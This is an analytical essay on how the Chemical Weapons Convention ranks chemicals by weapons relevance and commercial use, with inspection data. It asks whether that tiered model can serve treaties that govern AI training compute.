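# Weighing weapons relevance against commercial use when sorting AI compute into treaty tiers

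## What two tests does the Chemical Weapons Convention apply, and why try them on AI compute?

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) forbids its 193 members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they already have. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. Clapham and Hotchkiss, who work at the treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), give its ultimate aim as eliminating these weapons worldwide while promoting peaceful chemistry. These two goals conflict because factories use many of the same chemicals to make ordinary goods. Banning every ingredient of a chemical weapon would close a good part of the chemical industry.

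The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) sorts chemicals into lists, some of which inspectors watch more closely than others. It uses two tests together: how directly a chemical contributes to a weapon (its weapons relevance) and how large and widespread its legitimate trade is (its commercial ubiquity). Several groups of researchers now look to the CWC as a model for governing the computing hardware behind advanced AI. No AI treaty of that kind exists, so their proposals rest on an analogy whose strength depends on how well computer chips compare with chemicals.

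### The OPCW and the chemical industry

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the OPCW, based in The Hague, is run. A yearly conference of all members sets the budget and makes the main decisions, a 41-seat Executive Council oversees daily operations, and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General sends out inspectors. Each region must give some of its council seats to the states with its most advanced chemical industries. The organisation has little power to punish. Its members can suspend a state's rights or take a case to the UN Security Council, though a referral may achieve very little. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. Members suspended its OPCW rights in April 2021, but Russian vetoes shielded it in the Security Council.

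Most firms that deal with the OPCW are not suspected of anything. *The Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), a guide for American companies from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the routine. A company whose activity with certain chemicals passes a declaration threshold reports it to the government, which forwards the declaration to The Hague. If the activity also passes an inspection threshold, which is often higher, the site must be ready to receive inspectors. They check that production matches the declaration and that the site holds no undeclared chemicals from the most dangerous list. At sites working with chemicals on the two more closely watched lists, they also check that nobody has diverted material to a forbidden purpose. In 2006 the United States had more than 12,000 chemical plants. About 600 facilities were subject to inspection,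 and only about 75 of those handled chemicals on the treaty's lists.

Companies can keep some information secret during a visit by covering control panels and logging off computers. For the more sensitive sites, the government and the OPCW usually agree in advance which areas inspectors may enter and which records they may read.

### The scheduling guidelines

The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called Schedules. Verification is strictest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* opens with guidelines for deciding where a chemical belongs, and these contain both tests.

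The Convention has three criteria for Schedule 1. The first is that somebody has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. The second is that the chemical otherwise poses a "high risk" to the treaty, for at least one of three reasons. It may closely resemble a toxic chemical already on Schedule 1, in structure and in likely behaviour. It may have lethal or incapacitating toxicity and other properties that "would enable" its use as a weapon. Or it may be a precursor (an ingredient that reacts to form a toxic chemical) in the "final single technological stage" of making something on Schedule 1. That stage can happen in a factory or inside a munition, so the wording also covers weapons that mix their ingredients after firing. The third criterion is that the chemical has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

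Schedule 2 drops the criterion about history. A chemical may qualify if its toxicity and other properties "could enable" its use as a weapon, so that it poses a "significant risk". A precursor may qualify if it takes part in a reaction at the final stage of forming a Schedule 1 chemical or a toxic chemical on Schedule 2, or if it is important enough in producing such chemicals to pose a significant risk. The trade criterion is that nobody produces the chemical in "large commercial quantities" for permitted purposes.

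The Schedule 3 criteria again include whether a chemical has been produced, stockpiled or used as a weapon. They also cover a chemical that poses a "risk", with no adjective, either because its properties "might enable" its use as a weapon or because it is important in making certain chemicals on the other two lists. The last criterion is that industry "may" produce the chemical in large commercial quantities.

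| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons relevance** | | | |
| Risk to the treaty | "high risk" | "significant risk" | "risk" |
| Toxicity and other properties | "would enable" use as a weapon | "could enable" it | "might enable" it |
| Place of a precursor | Final single stage | A reaction at the final stage, or important in production | Important in production |
| Past as a weapon | Counts | No such criterion | Counts |
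| **Commercial ubiquity** | | | |
| Legitimate trade | "little or no use" | Not in "large commercial quantities" | May be in "large commercial quantities" |
| Commercial uses, as the Bureau of Industry and Security rates them | Low or none | Low or moderate | High |
| Example | Sarin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene |

The examples come from the OPCW's *The Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals*, an illustrated edition of the lists. Sarin is a nerve agent, thiodiglycol is a precursor, and phosgene is an industrial chemical that was also used as a poison gas in the First World War.

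Phosgene shows why the drafters needed the trade test. Armies have used it as a weapon, so it meets the first criterion of both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3. The Schedule 1 criterion it plainly fails is having little or no legitimate use. The danger test is needed for chemicals on none of the three schedules. The treaty also covers plants that make enough of these unlisted organic chemicals, known as "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). The Bureau of Industry and Security rates the chemicals' commercial uses as "high", the same as for Schedule 3, so the two groups have to be separated by danger.

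The trade test is also less of a single scale than a table suggests, because it considers use for Schedule 1 and the amount produced for Schedules 2 and 3. A chemical with one valuable medical use and a yearly output of a few kilograms would rate high on use and low on production. The criterion for Schedule 3 also allows for large-scale production without requiring it.

Under the guidelines, the criteria "shall be taken into account" in considering whether to list a chemical. The guidelines don't weight the criteria or set a tonnage at which a commercial quantity counts as large. If a chemical meets the danger criteria for one list and the trade criterion for another, somebody has to judge where it belongs.

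That judgement determines how closely inspectors watch a chemical, not whether it is a weapon. According to the Annex, the Schedules do not define chemical weapons, because under the treaty's general purpose criterion any toxic chemical held for a prohibited purpose is one, listed or not. Listing still has large practical effects. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a plant must declare its production of Schedule 1 chemicals above 100 grams a year, while the threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes, 300,000 times as much. Export rules also become less strict from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3. American firms may export Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members, but they may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member whose government certifies the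 end use.

### Computing power as the thing to control

In AI, "compute" means the processing power used to build and run models. It comes from accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which chip makers first designed for drawing images. A large model needs more processing power than one chip can supply, so developers link thousands of accelerators into a cluster inside a data centre, with connections fast enough for all the chips to work on one job.

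An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, the cluster processes huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model performs well. Inference comes afterwards, when the finished model computes answers to users' questions. The same accelerators can usually do both.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers. FLOPS is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of figures in regulatory proposals, such as an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for the capacity of a cluster. A cluster of that speed would reach the training ceiling in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, if no chip were ever idle. It would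 hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022 that peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOPS in a number format common in training. For this reason, analysts often count other chips in H100-equivalents.

Real clusters run slower than their peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore suggest memory speed and the bandwidth between chips as secondary checks, but keep FLOP and FLOPS as the main trigger because they are simpler. They call a compute threshold a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy for AI risk". It is indirect partly because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so someone must keep revising any fixed threshold. Also, no one can tell from the number of operations whether the resulting model reads X-rays or writes malicious code.

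Compute still attracts treaty designers, mainly because it is physical. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) names three areas where binding international controls might apply, which are particular uses of AI, its development, and the industrial inputs to that development. Accelerators are among those inputs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers monitoring training compute the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI, since data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could compel operators to hand over logs.

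Daley works through a model agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips, and an undeclared run of that size would be a breach. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The chemical treaty also uses thresholds, declarations, a secretariat and site visits, and it faces the same difficulty that access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a stricter draft, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would cap the size of training runs in FLOP and verify the cap by tracking AI chips and checking their use.

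A treaty that covers chips or data centres needs some basis for watching one cluster more closely than another, because inspectors cannot check everything equally. The Convention's Schedules were meant to solve the same problem for chemicals.

### Proposals to borrow the chemical model

A working group of the OPCW (2026) published a report on AI in March of that year. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, the report covers AI as a tool that makes chemical research faster and could make weapons easier to design. The proposals relevant here instead apply the methods of chemical control to AI.

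Al Ramiah and colleagues borrow the most from the CWC. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a system for stopping dangerously large training runs by restricting access to hardware, and the CWC is one of four precedents they study for it. They most value its precursor controls. The treaty covers the ingredients of a weapon as well as the weapon, and a compute regime would similarly govern the chips that a dangerous model needs, long before anyone has the model. In place of the yearly declarations by CWC members, they propose a global registry of compute and compulsory declarations of data centres. A new oversight body would take the role of the OPCW, auditing large data centres and demanding inspections of suspect sites. However, they describe the Schedules as classifying substances by "potential for misuse", which includes the danger test but omits the trade test. *Hardware-Level Governance of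 AI Compute* (2026), which draws on their paper, likewise describes the Schedules as classifying substances "by risk level". From that description, it is hard to see why phosgene sits two lists below sarin, or how a treaty should treat an item that is both dangerous and in wide commercial use.

Wasil and colleagues study the OPCW as an institution. They compare it with four other arrangements, covering nuclear safeguards, the US-Russian START treaties on strategic weapons, biological weapons and export controls. They examine each one's purpose and powers, who governed it and what happened when a member cheated. For AI, they conclude that verification is essential, that states with advanced industries may need reserved seats, and that help with peaceful uses gives countries a reason to join. They also expect governments to accept intrusive inspection only in proportion to the danger they perceive.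 These lessons don't draw on the Schedules, although sorting by danger and commercial use is one way to make inspection proportionate.

Wasil and colleagues credit the treaty's effectiveness partly to challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits that one member can request against another and that the target may not refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no challenge inspection has ever taken place. The record therefore gives that claim little support, although the possibility of an inspection may deter cheating.

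The most recent of the three proposals, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, takes account of this. It came out of a two-day research sprint that Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026, where participants worked with data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Andersson Sundén and her co-authors found that parties to two-party treaties nearly always inspect each other, whereas treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. They propose a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services would come first, and site visits second. Unusual patterns of compute use would trigger a challenge automatically, because states tend not to accuse a violator that has a powerful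 patron.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. They estimate that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons have changed little since 1997. OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Their main worry is dual use, meaning that one technology serves both civilian and military ends. They write that sarin has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons.

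The contrast is fair, but it compares AI with the easiest chemical on the lists to classify. Phosgene, which the treaty also covers, would be a closer match for a GPU. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws the comparison more carefully, rating the civilian and military sides of chemical and biological technology as having "limited separability" and those of AI as "inseparable". Limited separability was enough for the CWC's drafters because chemicals differ so much in their trade. Some have almost no legitimate buyers and others sell in large volumes, so the trade test could distinguish between them.

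AI accelerators may not differ as much in their commercial use. Al Ramiah and colleagues observe that the industry makes millions of AI chips a year for a wide range of civilian and commercial uses, which they treat as a logistical problem for their registry. The problem is more basic for a treaty with tiers, because there may be no chip with "little or no use" outside a forbidden project. If nearly every chip is commercial, it is unclear whether a double test built for chemicals can still sort chips into tiers.

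## What happens when a dangerous chemical is also a major industrial product?

Like phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine are major industrial chemicals that have been used as weapons. French forces fired hydrogen cyanide in the First World War, and it is on Schedule 3 with phosgene. German troops released chlorine at Ypres in 1915, but it is on none of the Convention's schedules. If the drafters had ranked chemicals by their record in war, all three would be near the top.

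### Seven chemicals and where they sit

Sarin is the simple case because it has no market. A state that wants some for testing gas masks or antidotes makes it at one small facility. The treaty text reproduced by NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, limits each reaction vessel there to 100 litres and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres to 500 litres. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The department, which administers the treaty in Britain, recorded one shipment of these chemicals into the UK in 2025.

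Thiodiglycol, on Schedule 2, is a solvent for inks and dyes, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. PFIB (perfluoroisobutene), on the same list, is a very poisonous waste gas that forms when factories make the materials for non-stick coatings. Hardly anyone wants PFIB for its own sake, but factories may still have to declare it. Under the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025), making a stable by-product counts as production and incinerating it counts as consumption.

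Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Manufacturers produce millions of tonnes of phosgene a year and use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate plastic. They use hydrogen cyanide to make nylon and the cyanide salts that mines use to extract gold. Triethanolamine is an ingredient of cosmetics, detergents and cement additives, but it can also be used to make a nitrogen mustard, a relative of mustard gas.

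Chlorine is produced in even larger quantities, at tens of millions of tonnes a year worldwide. Much of it goes into PVC plastic, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water.

| Chemical | Place in the treaty | Link to weapons | Site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Schedule 1 | Nerve agent | 100 g (research, medical or pharmaceutical production) | 100 g |
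| PFIB | Schedule 2 | Poison gas | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Thiodiglycol | Schedule 2 | Precursor of mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Phosgene | Schedule 3 | Used in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Hydrogen cyanide | Schedule 3 | Used in the First World War | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Triethanolamine | Schedule 3 | Precursor of a nitrogen mustard | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Chlorine | None | Used in the First World War and in Syria | No threshold | No threshold |

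Chlorine falls outside even the catch-all tier for unlisted chemicals (OCPFs), which covers only carbon compounds. A plant that makes only chlorine could produce a million tonnes a year without having to declare it. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for companies, notes that the treaty also leaves out basic inorganic products such as sulfuric acid and ammonia.

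The same handbook sorts the listed chemicals by whether companies commonly use or trade them. All 17 entries on Schedule 3 are in common use or trade. On Schedule 2, so are thiodiglycol and PFIB, but pinacolyl alcohol, a precursor of the nerve agent soman, is not. Even Schedule 1 includes a commonly traded chemical, saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories buy in tiny amounts to test seafood. Common use or trade therefore distinguishes Schedule 3 quite well but separates Schedules 1 and 2 poorly.

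### Thresholds that rise with trade

Quantity thresholds are the main way the treaty limits its burden on industry. *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in Accordance with Article VI*, a copy of part of the treaty's Verification Annex kept online by the Federation of American Scientists, gives the rules for Schedule 2. A site must declare if it produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold in any of the previous three years, or expects to next year. The table gives the thresholds for most precursors and toxic chemicals, but BZ, an incapacitating agent, has its own threshold of 1 kg. Inspectors may visit once the quantity reaches ten times the declaration threshold.

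In a Schedule 2 declaration, a company reports the exact amounts of each chemical it made, processed, consumed, imported and exported, along with the plant's production capacity and the purpose of the work.

The Schedule 3 rules, also from FAS, require much less. Only production triggers a site declaration, and the company looks back one year instead of three. The company reports output in five broad bands, the top two being 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes and above 100,000 tonnes. A site that makes 20,000 tonnes of phosgene reports the same band as one that makes 90,000. The national government must separately report the country's total production and trade in each chemical, so a very large change might still show up there.

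Only producers have to declare their sites, and that limit matters more than the tonnage. A factory that imports 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine has no Schedule 3 site to declare and need not expect a routine inspection because of those imports, which appear only in the national totals. A company that makes phosgene and uses it up on the same site does count as a producer. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains that the British form for Schedule 3 has a box for this "captive use".

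In Britain, the number of organisations making a yearly Schedule 3 declaration fell from 14 in 1998 to none in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That year, 253 organisations still reported smaller dealings in Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals for the national totals. A country can therefore keep using major industrial chemicals after its last declarable producer has closed.

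For unlisted organic chemicals, a site must declare if its combined output exceeds 200 tonnes a year. It must also declare if any one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* explains that these sites are included because their equipment might be able to make chemical agents. This tier therefore covers plants more for what they could make than for what they sell. That is closer to the problem of a data centre, whose operators can change its workload without changing the chips.

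### Mixtures and consumer goods

Many products contain small amounts of listed chemicals. If the treaty covered every dilute mixture, it would apply to paint shops and shampoo factories. The Verification Annex therefore requires declarations of low-concentration mixtures only where the weight of the chemical and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. It left members to agree on which percentages count as low.

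Member states agreed quickly about the less dangerous chemicals. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2 and 3* (2000) exempted from declaration any mixture with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2 precursor. The decision mentions the "economic and administrative implications" for member states, and the OPCW asked them to apply the limit by January 2002.

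Members took much longer to agree on when mixtures containing toxic Schedule 2 chemicals, such as PFIB, must be declared. The OPCW's scientific advisers reported on these chemicals in February 2001, but a review conference in 2008 still noted "with concern" that the question was unsettled. The OPCW decision that settled it, in December 2009, exempts mixtures with 1 per cent or less of such a chemical from declaration. It also exempts mixtures with between 1 and 10 per cent if the yearly amount of the chemical stays below the inspection threshold.

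The 1 per cent rule has no limit on total weight. Suppose a factory handles 5,000 tonnes a year of a waste stream containing 1 per cent PFIB. That waste contains 50 tonnes of the gas, which is 50 times the inspection threshold, but the factory does not have to declare any of it. The exemption relies entirely on PFIB being difficult to extract from the waste.

National practice has been uneven too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to Industry Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004) shows that the United States was exempting mixtures containing up to 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, far above the limit members had agreed four years earlier. WTTL's *Revised Guidelines on Chemical Weapons Convention Impact on Schedule 2A Chemicals* reports that a later American rule lowered the limit for toxic chemicals on Schedule 2. In July 2025 the OPCW sent members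 its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) to ask whether they had put the 2009 decision into law yet.

According to the 2004 guide, the American ban on exporting Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members exempts weak mixtures and ordinary ingredients of consumer goods packaged for retail sale. The same exemption for consumer goods means that a shampoo containing triethanolamine does not need the end-use certificate that a drum of the chemical would.

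### The general purpose criterion

Thresholds and exemptions leave a lot of dangerous material unmonitored. The treaty addresses this gap with the general purpose criterion. Article II classes toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of where or how it was made.

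The wording combines a test of intention with a test of plausibility. A waterworks may keep many tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but a soldier who packs one cylinder of it into a bomb has made a chemical weapon. A laboratory could plausibly keep a gram of sarin as a standard for testing detectors, but five tonnes would be too much for any research programme, whatever purpose its director claimed.

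Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity.

The criterion also lets the treaty cover new weapons when members are slow to update its lists of chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), members first amended the lists in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, when they added entries to Schedule 1. A nerve agent invented in the meantime was illegal from the start, even though no company had to declare it.

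Article II does not help anyone find a violation, however. In 2023 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. The attack was plainly illegal under Article II, but no routine inspection would have warned of it, because the treaty does not provide for routine inspections of chlorine. The investigation began after people had died. For chemicals traded in very large quantities, the Convention provides little early warning, but it remains a legal basis for condemning misuse afterwards.

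### What the chemical companies wanted

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), written by an agency that advised the US Congress, notes that earlier arms control treaties had rarely affected private industry directly. One exception was a treaty on medium-range missiles, under which inspectors visited the plants that built them. The Convention would affect thousands of companies that had never made a weapon.

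The negotiators worked at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. From the late 1980s, several governments held trial inspections at chemical plants on their own territory to find out whether inspectors could confirm what a plant was making without learning how it made it. Companies had an interest in the answer and helped with the trials.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Pugwash, a movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, did similar work on paper, asking fourteen experts to apply the draft treaty to thiodiglycol. SIPRI says the aim was to help the negotiators. Thiodiglycol was a good choice because it is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and a treaty that could not separate those uses would not work for many other chemicals. Papers from a planning meeting held by Pugwash/SIPRI (1990) cover random sampling and the monitoring of thiodiglycol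 through its life cycle. The people listed include Leo Zeftel, a consultant to the chemical company Du Pont and a former manager there. Another SIPRI volume has a paper by Zeftel and two colleagues on monitoring instruments, as well as a part on production statistics and the handling of sensitive information.

According to the 2004 guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, American industry's two main concerns were losing trade secrets and the direct cost of compliance. A trade secret could be as small as a new catalyst or the order in which chemicals enter a reactor. Even the quantity a plant produces can be valuable to a competitor.

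Companies got much of the secrecy they wanted. The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality, and the bureau credits the American chemical industry with a key role in writing it. Employees of the OPCW's secretariat must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors may see company records only if they and the host government agree that this would help. The output bands also benefit companies, whether or not any asked for them, because they conceal a plant's exact production.

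The treaty requires its members to avoid hampering economic and technological development. The American government went further in its own regulations, interpreting the treaty "wherever possible" to limit the number of facilities with duties under it. The bureau estimated that a Schedule 3 declaration would take a company 2.5 hours, compared with 11.9 hours for Schedule 2.

The bureau was writing for companies whose cooperation it needed, so it had reason to stress their influence. But the rules support its account, because they are lightest where the volume of business is greatest.

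### Does heavy trade mean low risk?

There are two possible explanations for why chemicals with large commercial uses get looser controls. One is that commercial use is evidence of safety. If nearly every tonne of phosgene becomes plastic, a given tonne is unlikely to become a weapon, and inspectors should spend their time elsewhere. The other is that widespread trade makes close inspection expensive and unpopular, so governments accepted a risk they would not have accepted from a chemical with few customers.

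If the first explanation is right, the enormous civilian market for AI accelerators is a reason to worry less about each chip, whereas if the second is right, it only makes the chips more expensive to monitor.

Some of the evidence supports the safety explanation. The thresholds within Schedule 2 run from 1 kg for BZ to 100 kg for PFIB and 1 tonne for precursors. None of these chemicals is supposed to be produced commercially in large quantities, so the thresholds seem to reflect how dangerous each group is. The bulk agents on Schedule 3 are also old weapons. A modern soldier's gas mask protects well against phosgene, whereas a nerve agent such as VX can kill through the skin. An army would need many tonnes of phosgene to affect a battle, so a threshold in tonnes makes sense.

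But danger explains only part of the gaps between the lists. By common military estimates, inhaled sarin is tens of times as lethal as phosgene, but its declaration threshold is 300,000 times lower. PFIB is a closer comparison because it attacks the lungs much as phosgene does. Toxicologists usually put it at about ten times as poisonous as phosgene, yet its declaration threshold is 300 times lower. Phosgene also has the worse history, since historians attribute most of the gas deaths of the First World War to it and no army is known to have used PFIB in battle.

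These ratios are rough, and nobody designed the thresholds to track toxicity alone. A laboratory-scale quantity of sarin could kill many people, but so could the 29 tonnes of phosgene that a plant may make each year without filing a site declaration.

Thiodiglycol and triethanolamine make a better test. Thiodiglycol is a precursor of mustard gas and triethanolamine of the nitrogen mustard HN3, both Schedule 1 agents. Each precursor resembles its agent in the same way and converts to it in a similar single step. Yet their thresholds differ by a factor of 30, and only thiodiglycol's users have to make declarations. This may be partly because armies have used mustard gas far more than HN3, but the more obvious reason is that triethanolamine goes into a huge range of ordinary products.

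The treaty also exempts a few chemicals by name from the families that Schedule 2 covers. One is fonofos, an insecticide that otherwise fits the description of a family of nerve-agent precursors. Two others belong to a family of amino alcohols that includes an ingredient of VX. These two may be less useful for making effective weapons, which could be part of why they were exempted, but all three were established commercial products.

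The aims of inspection also suggest this, since checking for diversion is one of them at Schedule 2 sites but not at Schedule 3 sites. That omission would be odd if the worry were about what happens to the phosgene, but it makes more sense if tracing every tonne through a large plastics industry looked impossible.

Treating trade as evidence of safety also ignores volume, since a chemical with a low risk per tonne can still pose a large total risk. If one chemical sells in 1,000 times the volume of another, its risk per tonne must be 1,000 times lower for the total risk to be equal. Larger quantities can also go missing unnoticed from a larger flow. An inspector who can measure a plant's output to within 1 per cent might miss 200 kg at a plant making 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but 1,000 tonnes at a plant making 100,000 tonnes of phosgene.

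Chlorine is the hardest case for the safety explanation. It is less poisonous than phosgene, which would justify a higher threshold, perhaps a much higher one, but doesn't explain why a gas with its history has none. The Syrian air force killed civilians with chlorine a century after its use at Ypres.

On balance, the record fits the view that the thresholds were a practical concession to industry better than the view that they measured risk. Danger seems to have set the rough order of the chemicals, and commercial use then widened the gaps between their thresholds. The bureau's guide treats the two as separate factors, with thresholds that fall as a chemical's risk rises and as its usefulness for peaceful purposes declines.

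The concession was easier to make because the chemicals with the largest markets were mostly not the ones modern armies wanted most. Governments could regulate phosgene lightly and still monitor nerve agents closely. An AI treaty could treat the most heavily used commercial accelerators the same way only if they were poorly suited to the work it restricted.

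## How much inspection does each chemical tier receive, and what does the lightest tier find?

The quantity thresholds determine which sites the OPCW may inspect. How often inspectors visit depends on how many inspectors the members pay for and how the organisation divides their time. At the end of 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 5,072 industrial sites open to inspection in 80 countries. It carried out 200 inspections that year. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, but few sites are close to the average because the OPCW visits some classes far more often than others.

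### Inspection effort in 2024

The OPCW measures inspection effort in inspector-days, where one inspector-day is one inspector's work for one day. The first four rows of this table are OPCW figures, and the last four are calculated from them by division.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | 28 | 457 | 400 | 4,617 |
| Sites open to inspection | 28 | 229 | 374 | 4,441 |
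| Inspections | 11 | 42 | 10 | 137 |
| Inspector-days | 229 | 755 | 98 | 1,141 |
| Share of industry inspector-days | 10% | 34% | 4% | 51% |
| Inspector-days per visit | 20.8 | 18.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Inspector-days per inspectable site | 8.2 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Average gap between visits | 2.5 years | 5.5 years | 37 years | 32 years |

Inspection effort per site falls about 31-fold from Schedule 1 to Schedule 3, with most of the drop between Schedules 2 and 3. Inspectors visit a Schedule 3 site about a seventh as often as a Schedule 2 site and spend roughly half as many inspector-days on each visit.

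Inspection does not decline further below Schedule 3. In 2024, plants making Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene received an average of 0.26 inspector-days each, the same as plants making only unlisted organic chemicals. The Schedule 3 plants also waited slightly longer between visits. Although Schedule 3 chemicals are more relevant to weapons, the two classes differ mainly in what companies have to declare. Copying the four classes for data centres would therefore create only three levels of inspection.

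The gaps of 37 and 32 years are averages based on one year's rate of inspections, not planned intervals. They overstate the wait at factories that make both phosgene and unlisted chemicals. The OPCW calls these mixed plant sites, and inspectors may visit them under either heading. Still, a typical Schedule 3 plant manager could expect about one inspection in a career.

OCPFs are the class least relevant to weapons, yet they received 1,141 of the OPCW's 2,223 industry inspector-days, more than the three Schedules combined. They received so many because they make up 88 per cent of the inspectable sites. The OPCW still strongly favours the more dangerous lists. If it had spread its inspector-days evenly over all sites, OCPFs would have received about 1,950. Their 4,441 sites instead averaged about a quarter of a day each.

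The inspection thresholds also work differently in each class. In Schedule 2 they exempt half of the declared sites, which leaves inspectors with a short list of the larger users. In Schedule 3 they exempt only 26 of 400 sites, and among OCPFs fewer than 4 per cent. Almost every declared plant in these two classes is therefore open to inspection, but the burden is light because inspections are rare.

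### How the OPCW chooses a site

The treaty's Verification Annex gives the OPCW the most freedom over Schedule 1. The number, length and timing of visits depend on the risk a facility poses, and the Annex sets no yearly maximum. There are only 28 Schedule 1 facilities, in 24 countries, so a small team can visit them all every few years.

Risk also guides the choice of Schedule 2 sites. The OPCW considers the chemical, the kind of plant, the work done there and the results of earlier inspections. It must also choose sites so that companies cannot predict when they will be inspected.

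A computer chooses which Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect by random draw, weighted to spread inspections fairly around the world and to reflect what the OPCW knows about each plant. A mixed plant site can be drawn in either class, so the OPCW counts a visit under one class as a visit under both, which lowers the site's chance of another visit soon afterwards.

The Annex also limits what inspectors may do once they have chosen a site:

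| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visits to one site in a year | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Most visits to one country in a year | No set limit | 3 plus 5% of its declared Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs, up to 20 | Shared with Schedule 3 |
| Notice before inspectors reach the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest visit, unless the country agrees to more | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

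The limit of two visits a year makes no difference to a plant that is inspected once in three decades, but the country limit can matter much more. A country with 100 plants in the two lightest classes can receive at most eight visits a year, or one for every 12 or 13 plants. The country limit rises with the number of plants until it reaches its maximum of 20 visits at 340 plants. A country with 1,000 plants would therefore receive at most one visit a year for every 50 plants, so the rule protects the largest chemical industries most.

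Notice periods are also a compromise. Five days' notice gives a company time to find its records and brief its staff. It also gives a dishonest company time to empty and rinse a reactor, although traces may survive. In 2024, members informally discussed lengthening the notice.

To save money on travel, the OPCW often sends a team to several sites on one trip. It made 54 such trips in 2024, most of them within a single country.

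### What the inspectors found

The most serious result of an inspection is an "uncertainty", a doubt about compliance that inspectors could not resolve. The Director-General must then ask the government to explain, and must tell the Executive Council if the doubt remains. In 2024 inspectors recorded no uncertainties, but eleven inspections left issues that needed further attention. After 108 inspections, more than half of the year's total, inspectors recommended that the country provide more complete information in its declarations.

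The OPCW gives these results only for all 200 inspections together, but the totals imply a minimum for OCPFs. Inspectors made 63 visits to sites on the three Schedules. Even if every one of those visits led to a request for a fuller declaration, the other 45 requests must have come from OCPF visits. Inspectors therefore found gaps in the declarations on at least 45 of the 137 OCPF visits, or just under a third. The ten Schedule 3 visits could have led to anywhere from zero to ten requests.

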